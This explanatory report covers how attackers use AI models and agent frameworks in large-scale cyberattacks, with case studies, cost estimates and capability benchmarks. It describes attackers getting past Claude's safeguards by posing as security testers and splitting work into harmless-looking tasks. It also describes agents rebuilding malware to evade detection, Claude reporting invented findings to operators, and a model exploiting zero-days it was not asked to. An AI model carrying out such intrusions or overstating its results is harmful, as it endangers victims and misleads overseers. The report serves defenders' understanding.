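# AI in large-scale cyberattacks: how attackers steal, manipulate and build models, and whether defenders can harden systems first

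## How does a cyberattack work, and what can an AI model do in one?

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission to spy on it, steal from it, damage it or hold it to ransom. Security specialists call the attacker a threat actor, whether it is a lone criminal, a ransomware gang or an intelligence service. In most intrusions, the threat actor studies a target, finds a way in, collects passwords, works towards the important systems and then steals or locks up the data there.

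Until recently, people did nearly all of this themselves with simple tools. Hamin and Scott's *Hacking with AI* (2024), a survey for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found no evidence yet that a language model could get through several stages of an attack without a person in between. That evidence came in November 2025, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had left 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to Claude. A year later, the FBI warned organisations in its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) about freely available software that automates an intrusion from the first scan to the theft of data.

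This section uses an invented company, Tarnbrook Freight, as its example victim. It has 120 employees, a single IT manager and a website where customers book lorries.

### Flaws and fixes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. For example, Tarnbrook's booking form might accept any file a visitor uploads, and the server might run the file if it is a program. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses such a flaw. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes work, and many known vulnerabilities never get a reliable one.

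Tarnbrook bought its booking software, as thousands of other small firms did, and only the maker can properly repair it. The repair comes as a patch, an update that removes the flaw. If attackers use the vulnerability before the maker has issued a patch, it is called a zero-day, because defenders have had zero days to fix it. Once the patch is out, the vulnerability is called an n-day. It is then publicly known, and still open wherever nobody has installed the update. Tarnbrook's IT manager installs updates on the first Monday of the month, so if a patch comes out the next day, the form stays open for about a month after the flaw becomes public.

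The patch also helps the attacker directly, because anyone can compare the software before and after the update, a practice called patch diffing, and the changed lines point to the flaw. Specialists used to do this by hand. In November 2026 Google's threat analysts described a server on which AI agents compared versions of popular web applications, drafted exploits and launched them with no person involved, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Many of the exploits that models write are useless. After patches for two PHP flaws came out that October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online.

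### Models, agents and attack frameworks

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text, including program code. A chatbot can explain a scanner's output or draft a script, but a person has to run the script and report the result. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command, in a loop that can run for hours.

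An attack framework is software that puts one or more AI agents to work on an intrusion. It splits the goal into tasks, gives the agents tools, records the machines and passwords found so far and moves the operation from one stage to the next. ARTEX, the program in the FBI's warning, is one such framework. Its user states an aim in ordinary language, and specialised agents turn that into commands. It connects to outside models, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese DeepSeek, rather than containing its own. Its developer said it was meant for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems to find flaws before criminals do. Penetration testers and criminals need much the same tools, which is a large part of why good ones are so easy to get.

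A model's weights are the numbers fixed by its training, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. The companies behind most frontier models (the most capable at a given time) keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. This lets them use several safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and checking who the customer is. Cyberattacks are hard for these safeguards to catch because little of the work looks criminal by itself. For example, the framework in Anthropic's report gave Claude small technical tasks that each seemed legitimate on their own.

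### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, which sorts them by purpose, from reconnaissance to "impact". Real intrusions skip steps and return to earlier ones, but the usual order is adequate for describing Tarnbrook.

Reconnaissance comes first. A human attacker reads the company's website and its employees' public profiles, notes the pattern of its email addresses, and then runs scanning programs to learn which of its machines can be reached from the internet and what software they use. An AI agent can run the scanner itself, read the results and choose where to look next, and it can do so for Tarnbrook and fifty other hauliers at once. In the campaign that Anthropic described, Claude catalogued hundreds of services and kept a separate working record for each target. Hamin and Scott thought that AI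 would add little to the scanning because good tools already existed, which was reasonable for a model that a hacker only consults.

An attacker can first get in through a person or a machine. Phishing, a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, was the most common way data breaches began in the 2023 IBM figures that Hamin and Scott cite. A fraudster used to have to choose between sending one careful email to Tarnbrook's accounts clerk and sending one clumsy email to a hundred thousand strangers. With a model, the fraudster can send everyone a careful email. Two studies from 2023 found that emails by skilled humans still drew more clicks than a model's, so models at first helped attackers by producing more emails and writing fluently in foreign languages. Today's models write much better.

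The attacker's other route is the booking form. A person would look for a suitable flaw, find or write an exploit, and try it. In an example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a vulnerability, writing and testing an exploit, using it and looking around inside, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack.

Once inside, the attacker looks for credentials, meaning passwords and the keys and certificates that programs use to log in to one another. Tarnbrook, like most firms, has left some of these in configuration files. Testing every credential on every system is tedious for a person but well suited to an agent. Claude extracted credentials, tested them across the victim's systems and worked out which gave access to what, while its operators reviewed what it had collected and decided whether to use the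 credentials on the most sensitive machines.

The first account an intruder gets into is seldom very useful. Tarnbrook's clerk can open invoices but cannot create users or switch off the antivirus software, so the intruder needs to gain an administrator's rights, a step called privilege escalation. This may take a second vulnerability, or just an administrator's password that somebody saved in the wrong place. An intruder has to know the operating system well enough to spot the opening, and an AI agent already has much of that knowledge. The FBI notes that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

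The intruder then moves from the clerk's computer to the bookings server, to payroll and to the backups, a stage called lateral movement. It involves making decisions in an unfamiliar network, so it used to require experienced people. Most attackers who use AI still do not use it for this stage. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to write malware and only 54 had used it for lateral movement. By the researchers' own scoring, those 54 were also markedly more dangerous on average. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and knew a fair amount about, so the proportions may differ among those it missed.

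The attacker's last step depends on its goal. A spy copies files out. A ransomware gang often copies them and then encrypts the originals, so that it can charge Tarnbrook once for the key and again for not publishing the copies. Human gangs have had little time to read what they steal, and often threaten to publish gigabytes of it unsorted. An AI agent can read all of it. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent two to six hours copying records from a database and sorting them by value, which took five to twenty minutes of human attention.

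Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reading in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* by running language models over half a million emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and over 30 per cent of its hits were wrong. A model found more than 600, with fewer than 5 per cent wrong. It also found evidence of an executive's affair with another employee, which a blackmailer could use. The conventional scan cost $1.50 and the models $60 to $100, but this difference matters less every year as models get cheaper.

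In practice, an attack runs less smoothly than a list of stages suggests. Claude's reports to its operators included credentials that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so people had to check them. Google's analysts also observe that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Either fault could ruin an operation for a spy with one valuable target. These faults may hardly matter to a criminal with a thousand targets, who needs only some of the attacks to work.

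### What "at scale" means

Carlini and colleagues distinguish deep attacks, which put great effort into one valuable victim, from wide attacks, which use the same crude method on millions. Human labour is expensive, so attackers have nearly always had to choose between the two. Attacking at scale with AI means giving many victims the individual attention that only a few could get before.

For a criminal, an attack on a given target pays if

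chance of success × gain from a success > cost of the attempt.

The figures below are an illustration and come from no real campaign.

| | Skilled people | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | $10,000 | $50 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 1% |
| Gain from a success | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected gain per target | $2,500 | $500 |
| Expected profit per target | −$7,500 | +$450 |
| Chance of success needed to break even | 20% | 0.1% |

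The agents' attacks succeed only a fifth as often as those of skilled people, but they still make money because each attack costs far less. With $50,000, skilled people can attack five companies and achieve an average of 0.25 break-ins. Agents with the same budget can attack a thousand companies and break into ten. The $10,000 cost of a skilled attack had protected Tarnbrook more than its IT manager's diligence had, because the company was never worth that much to attack.

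Carlini and colleagues use a slightly different formula, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit. This explains why criminals have concentrated on widely used software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to make than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. If models bring that cost down far enough, obscure booking software becomes worth attacking as well.

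The $50 figure is uncertain. The research prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) used about $0.70 worth of model access for each complete run, but that leaves out servers, failed attempts, negotiating with victims and laundering their money, and some of this work still takes people. The gain is just as uncertain. Small firms cannot pay large ransoms, and if a success brought in $5,000 instead of $50,000, the agents in the table would only break even. The general point still holds across a fair range of numbers, though. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, the Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee predicts that wider reach will probably make up for any fall in success rates.

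### Where attackers get a model

All of this requires a capable model, and a threat actor can come by one in several ways.

- It can open an ordinary account and lie about its purpose, as the group in Anthropic's report did when its operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests.
- It can steal access that somebody else pays for, a practice known as LLMjacking, which in the worst cases of 2026 ran up charges of $1 million before anyone stopped it, according to Help Net Security.
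- It can try to steal the weights themselves, which would let it run the model on its own machines, out of the developer's sight.
- It can subvert AI tools that the victim already uses, as suspected North Korean hackers did when they altered a settings file so that starting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, downloaded a backdoor, an episode that Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* recounts.
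- It can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run and alter, or build a model of its own.

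## What have attackers done with AI so far?

The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 gained access to Anthropic's model the easiest way, by using ordinary accounts and a false story. By December 2026 criminals, students and hackers working for several states had done much the same, and anyone could download software for doing it. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from companies with products or services to sell. AI developers report on their own users and cannot see what the same people do with a rival's model. Security firms report on clients who hired them, or on servers that careless attackers left open to the internet.

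### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 (GTG is short for "generative threat group"). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and found signs that the group handed its access to other teams after the initial operation, as one would expect of a state service with several departments.

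The operators chose the targets, then intervened mainly to approve the most important steps. In a shorter account, Anthropic puts their involvement at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work is based on the speed and volume of the traffic. At its peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, several per second, and far more data went into the model than text came out. People can't type that fast, so the traffic is good evidence that Claude was issuing the commands. It is weaker evidence of how much the campaign depended on the people who picked the victims and approved the attacks.

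The group used hardly any malware of its own. It relied on the open-source scanners and password crackers that penetration testers use, and built only the software that connected these tools to Claude. Anthropic concluded that others could copy the method quickly. By September 2026, when it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, the company was finding the method among every class of attacker it investigated.

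Claude invented findings, such as the passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check each result. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models still make these errors, but attackers have since built some of the checking into their software, so a person no longer has to catch them all. Among the groups in Anthropic's 2026 report, one retested whether each finding gave working access before recording it, another had agents check the findings of different models, and a third told its agents to demand evidence.

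### What 832 banned accounts were doing

The study by Guru and colleagues gives some idea of how exceptional GTG-1002 was. For each of the 832 banned accounts, the researchers summarized what the user had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE's catalogue. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

Guru and colleagues also scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. Conventional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. The researchers added them instead so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still show up. The score measures how worrying an account looked to Anthropic and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

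Most of the accounts in the sample (560, or 67.3 per cent) used Claude to prepare malware, while 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to move through a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. The scoring method may account for some of that gap, because a model working inside a victim's network is by definition contributing a lot.

The study's most quoted result is that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also point to a change in what people asked for. Between the two halves of the year, searches for valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. These shifts are small compared with the rise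 of more than 22 percentage points in the risk share, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Attackers probably became more dangerous over the year, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

The researchers also kept only accounts with enough detail to map, and someone who runs a whole intrusion through Claude leaves a much longer record than someone who asks for one script. The 6.5 per cent could therefore be too high for Claude's malicious users in general. It could also be too low for attackers in general, if the capable ones avoid Claude or don't get caught.

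These doubts apply less to the study's finding about skill. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, though dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. It stood out because its software strung the techniques together with so little help. Investigators will now often be wrong if they count techniques to judge whether an intruder is a teenager or an intelligence service.

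### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

Until 2026, most known cases of attackers using AI to exploit software involved flaws that were already public. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several prominent criminal groups were planning to use it together against many victims. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. It let an attacker with a valid password skip two-factor authentication, the second check (often a code from a phone) meant to make a stolen password useless. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have stopped the attacks before they began.

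Google inferred the authorship from the exploit itself, a Python script with tutorial-like explanatory notes, detailed help menus and a textbook layout. The script also included a severity score for the vulnerability. Such scores are given to published flaws, and this flaw was still secret, so the score was made up. Criminals seldom document their work this thoroughly, and hardly any would invent a severity score.

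This is strong evidence that a model wrote the script. Google also has "high confidence" that a model helped to find the flaw, but the evidence for that is thinner. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login code that trusted something it should have checked. Conventional scanners tend to miss this kind of mistake because they look for crashes and badly handled input. A language model can read the code, work out what the developer intended and notice that the exception defeats it. But a good human researcher can do the same, and might then have asked a model to write the script. Google believes the attackers used a model other than its own Gemini, so it could not look up the conversation.

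According to the same report, APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Google thinks building such a large collection of exploits would have been impractical without AI.

### Spies, students and a lone hacktivist

The cases in Anthropic's September report date from December 2025 to August 2026. The longest concerns GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group. Anthropic says its findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers who Western governments say are part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones.

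GTG-20006 automated the rewriting of detected malware, a chore that used to slow spies down. When a security company discovers new malware, it issues a signature that lets its products recognise the file, and the attackers have to rewrite their tool. GTG-20006 had AI agents watch whether any security product flagged its malware. If one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the program until nothing flagged it, then put it back on the servers ready for use. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to the defenders, "at least in theory". The method works against signatures, but would help much less against a product that looks for odd behaviour on the network.

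The human operators mainly revised the written instructions that drove these workflows. In live intrusions they took a larger part, choosing each target while Claude ran the commands, collected passwords and moved through the network. The results were considerable:

- The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system.
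- It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, looking for people connected with Ukraine.
- It took over WhatsApp accounts, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials in this way.
- It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

Four other groups in the report had less in common with a spy service, and were able to do surprisingly similar things.

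| Group | What people did | What Claude did | Targets and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters | Set broad goals and made the ransom demands | Studied each network, wrote and ran scripts, sorted the data | One breached software provider exposed data from about 200 of its customers; another victim lost control of its cloud systems in about three hours |
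| GTG-10007, Chinese speakers probably based in Changsha, two of them undergraduates | Built the tools, read the output and carried out break-ins by hand | Searched security products for flaws and scanned foreign governments | About 50 organisations targeted; student data stolen; over a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking and after money | Set the limits of each attack | Ran scanning and exploitation agents in parallel | 26 gigabytes taken from one victim; about 30 AI companies attacked in four days; failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |
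| GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacktivist | Chose political targets | Helped write exploits, reviewed code and managed sub-agents | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

Anthropic picked these as its most notable cases and says they are not typical. It found no use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in any of the cyber operations. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so their results are a poor guide to what the strongest models would let them do.

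The hacktivist is the more surprising entry in the table. Using stolen access to Claude, this person built a search engine for looking up members of a political movement by name, loaded it with tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data, and put it on the dark web. A team of programmers could have built this in 2020, but one person almost certainly could not have done so while also attempting 42 break-ins, as the hacktivist did.

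Cases involving other companies' products suggest that the pattern is not limited to Claude. Russian-speaking criminals used Cursor, a coding assistant owned by SpaceX, against a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2026). ITPro describes a case from Google's September report in which a criminal used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass password theft in under six hours.

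### ARTEX and the FBI's warnings

Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in its report, which a developer can do when the attacker depends on its servers. This is less effective against attackers whose framework works with any model, because they can switch to another. Google's November 2026 report names four such frameworks that threat actors were using or trying out: ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, all four can find and exploit fairly simple vulnerabilities, get a model to write single-use attack code, and change tactics based on the target's responses. Some of the attackers in Anthropic's report, including GTG-50020 and the French hacktivist, had already used PentAGI.

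ARTEX spread fastest. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) identifies its developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, and dates its release on the code-sharing site GitHub to August 2026, though other accounts of the FBI's alert say July. Attackers were misusing it by August. On 8 October, Li withdrew it and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it.

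By then there were many copies, and someone was selling a commercial version. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet at some point between June and late November. About nine in ten of these (7,596) first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count measures the software's spread rather than the number of criminals using it.

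The FBI's alert of 13 November listed victims' industries, from banking and defence to healthcare, but described few break-ins. In one campaign, attackers stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, attackers compromised a backup service from the software company ConnectWise and used it to try to access the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 customers. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that the 2,250 figure counts attempted sign-ins, and that the FBI named no hospital or government department as a confirmed victim.

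The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' own installations. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026), DeepSeek's cheap Flash models were the most common because they were capable and had no visible safeguards against requests presented as penetration testing.

In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) found no evidence that ARTEX had caused any of the large technology failures, including a nationwide grounding of flights, that occurred in the United States the week the alert came out. Some people had connected the failures to the alert because of the timing.

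In a second warning, issued on 5 December, the FBI said that attackers had been using AI against government and law enforcement bodies, among others, since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" such attacks. The FBI named no victims and gave no count, and it said that people still choose the targets and supervise the tools.

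Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* cites a New York Times report that officials increasingly suspect hackers affiliated with China used ARTEX to get into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and systems at the Agriculture Department. American agencies have not publicly confirmed the Chinese connection, and China denies it.

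A case in Taiwan is better documented. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by Tenable, which sells security software, says that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed a nearly autonomous attack in July 2026. Agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took control of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days.

### CAIRN and the price of a break-in

CAIRN's author describes it as a general problem-solver and says it was never meant for hacking. A user gives it a starting point and a goal. The model reviews the facts so far, chooses one action and runs it, and the framework records the result as a new fact. These steps repeat until the model reaches the goal or has nothing left to try, or the user stops it.

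Chinese-speaking attackers used an open-source AI penetration-testing framework against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, including semiconductor suppliers, defence bodies and human rights groups. They broke into or took data from 10 of them. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports these findings from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 believes that one operator or a small team carried out all the attacks. The operator often typed only a web address and a one-line goal. For at least one target, though, somebody had given the agents shared passwords and the addresses of the victim's remote-access systems, so people did more of the work than the typed instructions suggest.

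Amazon found another CAIRN installation, whose operator had told the agents to break into servers at universities in East Asia. At one university, the agents failed for nearly a full day. They spent about 16 hours on a single database server, then collected some 80 real usernames from staff directories and research papers and tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, none of which worked. They then turned to an application for analysing medical images, found a previously unreported vulnerability in it, and went from studying the application to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), the operator then stepped in for one session to direct them to a second university that ran the same software.

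A person might have given up after the first afternoon. The agents cost very little to keep going, and a Reuters report that appeared in The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* shows just how little. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge came across about two dozen open CAIRN installations in October and watched the hackers at work. The busiest, a Chinese speaker, had set agents on more than 1,200 websites, mainly online shops, since 25 September. They broke into more than 100, including sites belonging to the tractor maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for text. In round numbers:

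- $5,000 ÷ 1,200 targets ≈ $4.17 per target
- $5,000 ÷ 100 break-ins = $50 per break-in, including the cost of the failures
- 100 break-ins ÷ 1,200 targets ≈ 8 per cent success

This hacker spent far less per target and succeeded far more often than in the made-up Tarnbrook Freight example, which assumed $50 per target and a 1 per cent success rate. An average return of more than $50 per break-in would cover the token bill. Successful intrusions typically took about 23 hours each, or about 2,300 hours for all hundred. The agents fitted those hours, more than most people work in a year, into three weeks.

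The $5,000 is an estimate, as TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes, and it leaves out servers, the hacker's own time and whatever it takes to turn access into money. Fagerland also relied on the agents' own records, which tend to overstate results. With ARTEX, Amazon likewise recorded what agents claimed to have achieved on other people's systems but could not verify it. Reuters got some corroboration by contacting the victims. Deere and SharkNinja had both dealt with an incident, two smaller businesses acknowledged one, and the engine maker Cummins said it was investigating a report about a supplier's site. Most of the others did not reply. Deere saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support pages. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took from anyone.

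Even if half of the claimed break-ins never happened, the real ones would have cost only $100 each. Other CAIRN users have certainly profited from it. The Israeli company Gambit Security reconstructed a campaign in which an operator combined CAIRN with two other frameworks, compromised at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 valid payment card records.

### From patch to attack without a person

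In all the campaigns above, someone chose the targets or at least supplied a list. The program that Google calls exploit_agent, the one from the exposed server that turned patches into exploits, needed less human direction. It ran around the clock and used several models, some of them on the operator's own machines. Google's Kelli Vanderlee explains in Information Age that AI helped attackers find a flaw and write the exploit in the May case, but here it also carried out the attack.

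The server held data stolen from victims and scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are hidden programs that let an intruder send commands to a web server. One script removed webshells left by rival hackers. Comments in Russian suggest that the developer or operator spoke Russian, and the records showed a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education sites.

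N-days suit this sort of automation. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports Google's reasoning that a model looking for a zero-day has to search a whole program, while a model working from a patch only has to read the old code, the new code and the maker's notes on the change.

Google has not shown how well exploit_agent worked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that the company gave no number of victims and did not establish that any exploit from the system led to the thefts. The operator could have stolen the data by hand, using the other scripts on the server. Google found a system built to go from a patch to an attack without human involvement, run by someone who also had stolen data. That is worrying, but it does not prove that the system carried out a series of fully automatic break-ins.

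Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the discovery and promotes the company's AI defence product on the same page, so Google had a commercial reason to present the discovery dramatically. Eight months earlier, Google's incident-response unit, Mandiant, had written that it did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches came directly from AI. The two statements are compatible, since they cover different years and much happened in between. Mandiant also works mainly from the traces intruders leave on a victim's systems, and it can be hard to tell from these whether a person or an agent entered a command.

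### How new are the methods?

Nearly all the intrusions in this record began with a stolen or guessed password, an old vulnerability, or a service that should not have been open to the internet. After studying the CAIRN attacks on 19 organisations, Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number and reach of the attacks but not their complexity, and that patching and careful handling of passwords still work. Anthropic said much the same about its own cases.

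The zero-days are only a partial exception. The flaw in the medical imaging application was previously unknown, but textbooks have for decades described this type of flaw, in which a program accepts a file name without checking where the file will end up. Finding another takes patience rather than originality. Such discoveries still matter for defenders, because the search used to take people a lot of time and a company cannot install a patch for a vulnerability that nobody has reported.

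People also remain better at some of the work. In another campaign by a Chinese-speaking hacker, Unit 42 found that a DeepSeek agent picked targets, fetched exploit tools and launched attacks without supervision, but the damage the researchers could confirm came from manual exploitation. In several of the worst breaches in Anthropic's September report, a person also directed every step.

All of this evidence comes from attackers who got caught, many of them careless. Fagerland could watch the hackers because they had left their control panels open, and Amazon and Google made their discoveries the same way. Neither AI companies nor researchers' scans would detect a disciplined group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers and locked its control panel. We can probably learn a good deal from the public record about cheap mass attacks, but rather little about the best intelligence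 services. Google expects attackers to become stealthier, and in mid-November it forecast sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, or between February and May 2027.

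## How much of an attack can the best models carry out alone?

The attackers in the public record mostly used cheap or mid-range models. Most of what we know about the strongest models comes from tests by governments, developers and security companies. In December 2026, the British government's testers reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-secured simulated company network without human help, though nobody was defending it. Eight months earlier, the best model they had tested could take over only a badly secured network, and it succeeded in three attempts out of ten.

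There are three kinds of test: short hacking exercises, benchmarks in which a model writes exploits, and simulated networks that it has to break into from start to finish. Testers normally switch off a model's safeguards first, to measure its ability separately from its refusal training. The scores therefore apply to an attacker who has got round the safeguards, not to an ordinary customer.

### Short hacking exercises

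In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each exercise tests a skill such as cryptography, attacking websites or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, has a large set of these exercises at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected organisations, succeeded at expert-level exercises 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

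AISI also estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, and uses this to work out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports two estimates of how quickly this length is growing. In November 2025, the institute put the doubling time at 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the first rate, the tasks would be nearly three times as long after a year, and at the second, nearly six times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

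Other researchers have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports. Figures from METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering in general, imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

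AISI cannot follow the trend much further with these exercises. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. The exercises also leave out most of what makes an intrusion difficult. A model gets one small system, knows the system has a weakness, and doesn't have to combine what it finds with anything else.

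### Writing exploits

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model's score is the share of attack goals it achieves. The most serious goal is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses the benchmark in its evaluations. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives the spring scores as 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

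The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had barely shown in AISI's exercises. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher at the expert level, with 71.4 per cent against 68.6 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two were close to the maximum, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

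ExploitBench lasted only a few months longer before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on it in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cautions that the model might have come across the flaws during training, so the company compiled 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39 per cent on these and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5 per cent, according to a copy of OpenAI's results in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Sol had scored 78.5 per cent on the original set. Training data may not explain the whole drop, because OpenAI describes the newer results in terms of arbitrary code execution, which is harder to achieve than the lesser goals. Still, 39 per cent is probably the better indication of how Astra would do with a newly published flaw. Astra also found and used two zero-days during this test without being asked to.

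In both versions, the model starts from a flaw that someone else found. FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, does not supply one. The model gets current software or hardware and a goal, and must work out how to reach it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
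| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so people are evidently not very good at predicting which challenges will be difficult for a model. Astra's discoveries included a zero-day in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server, and another in the JavaScript engine of a common browser. For the browser test, the testers had switched off the sandbox, which normally stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

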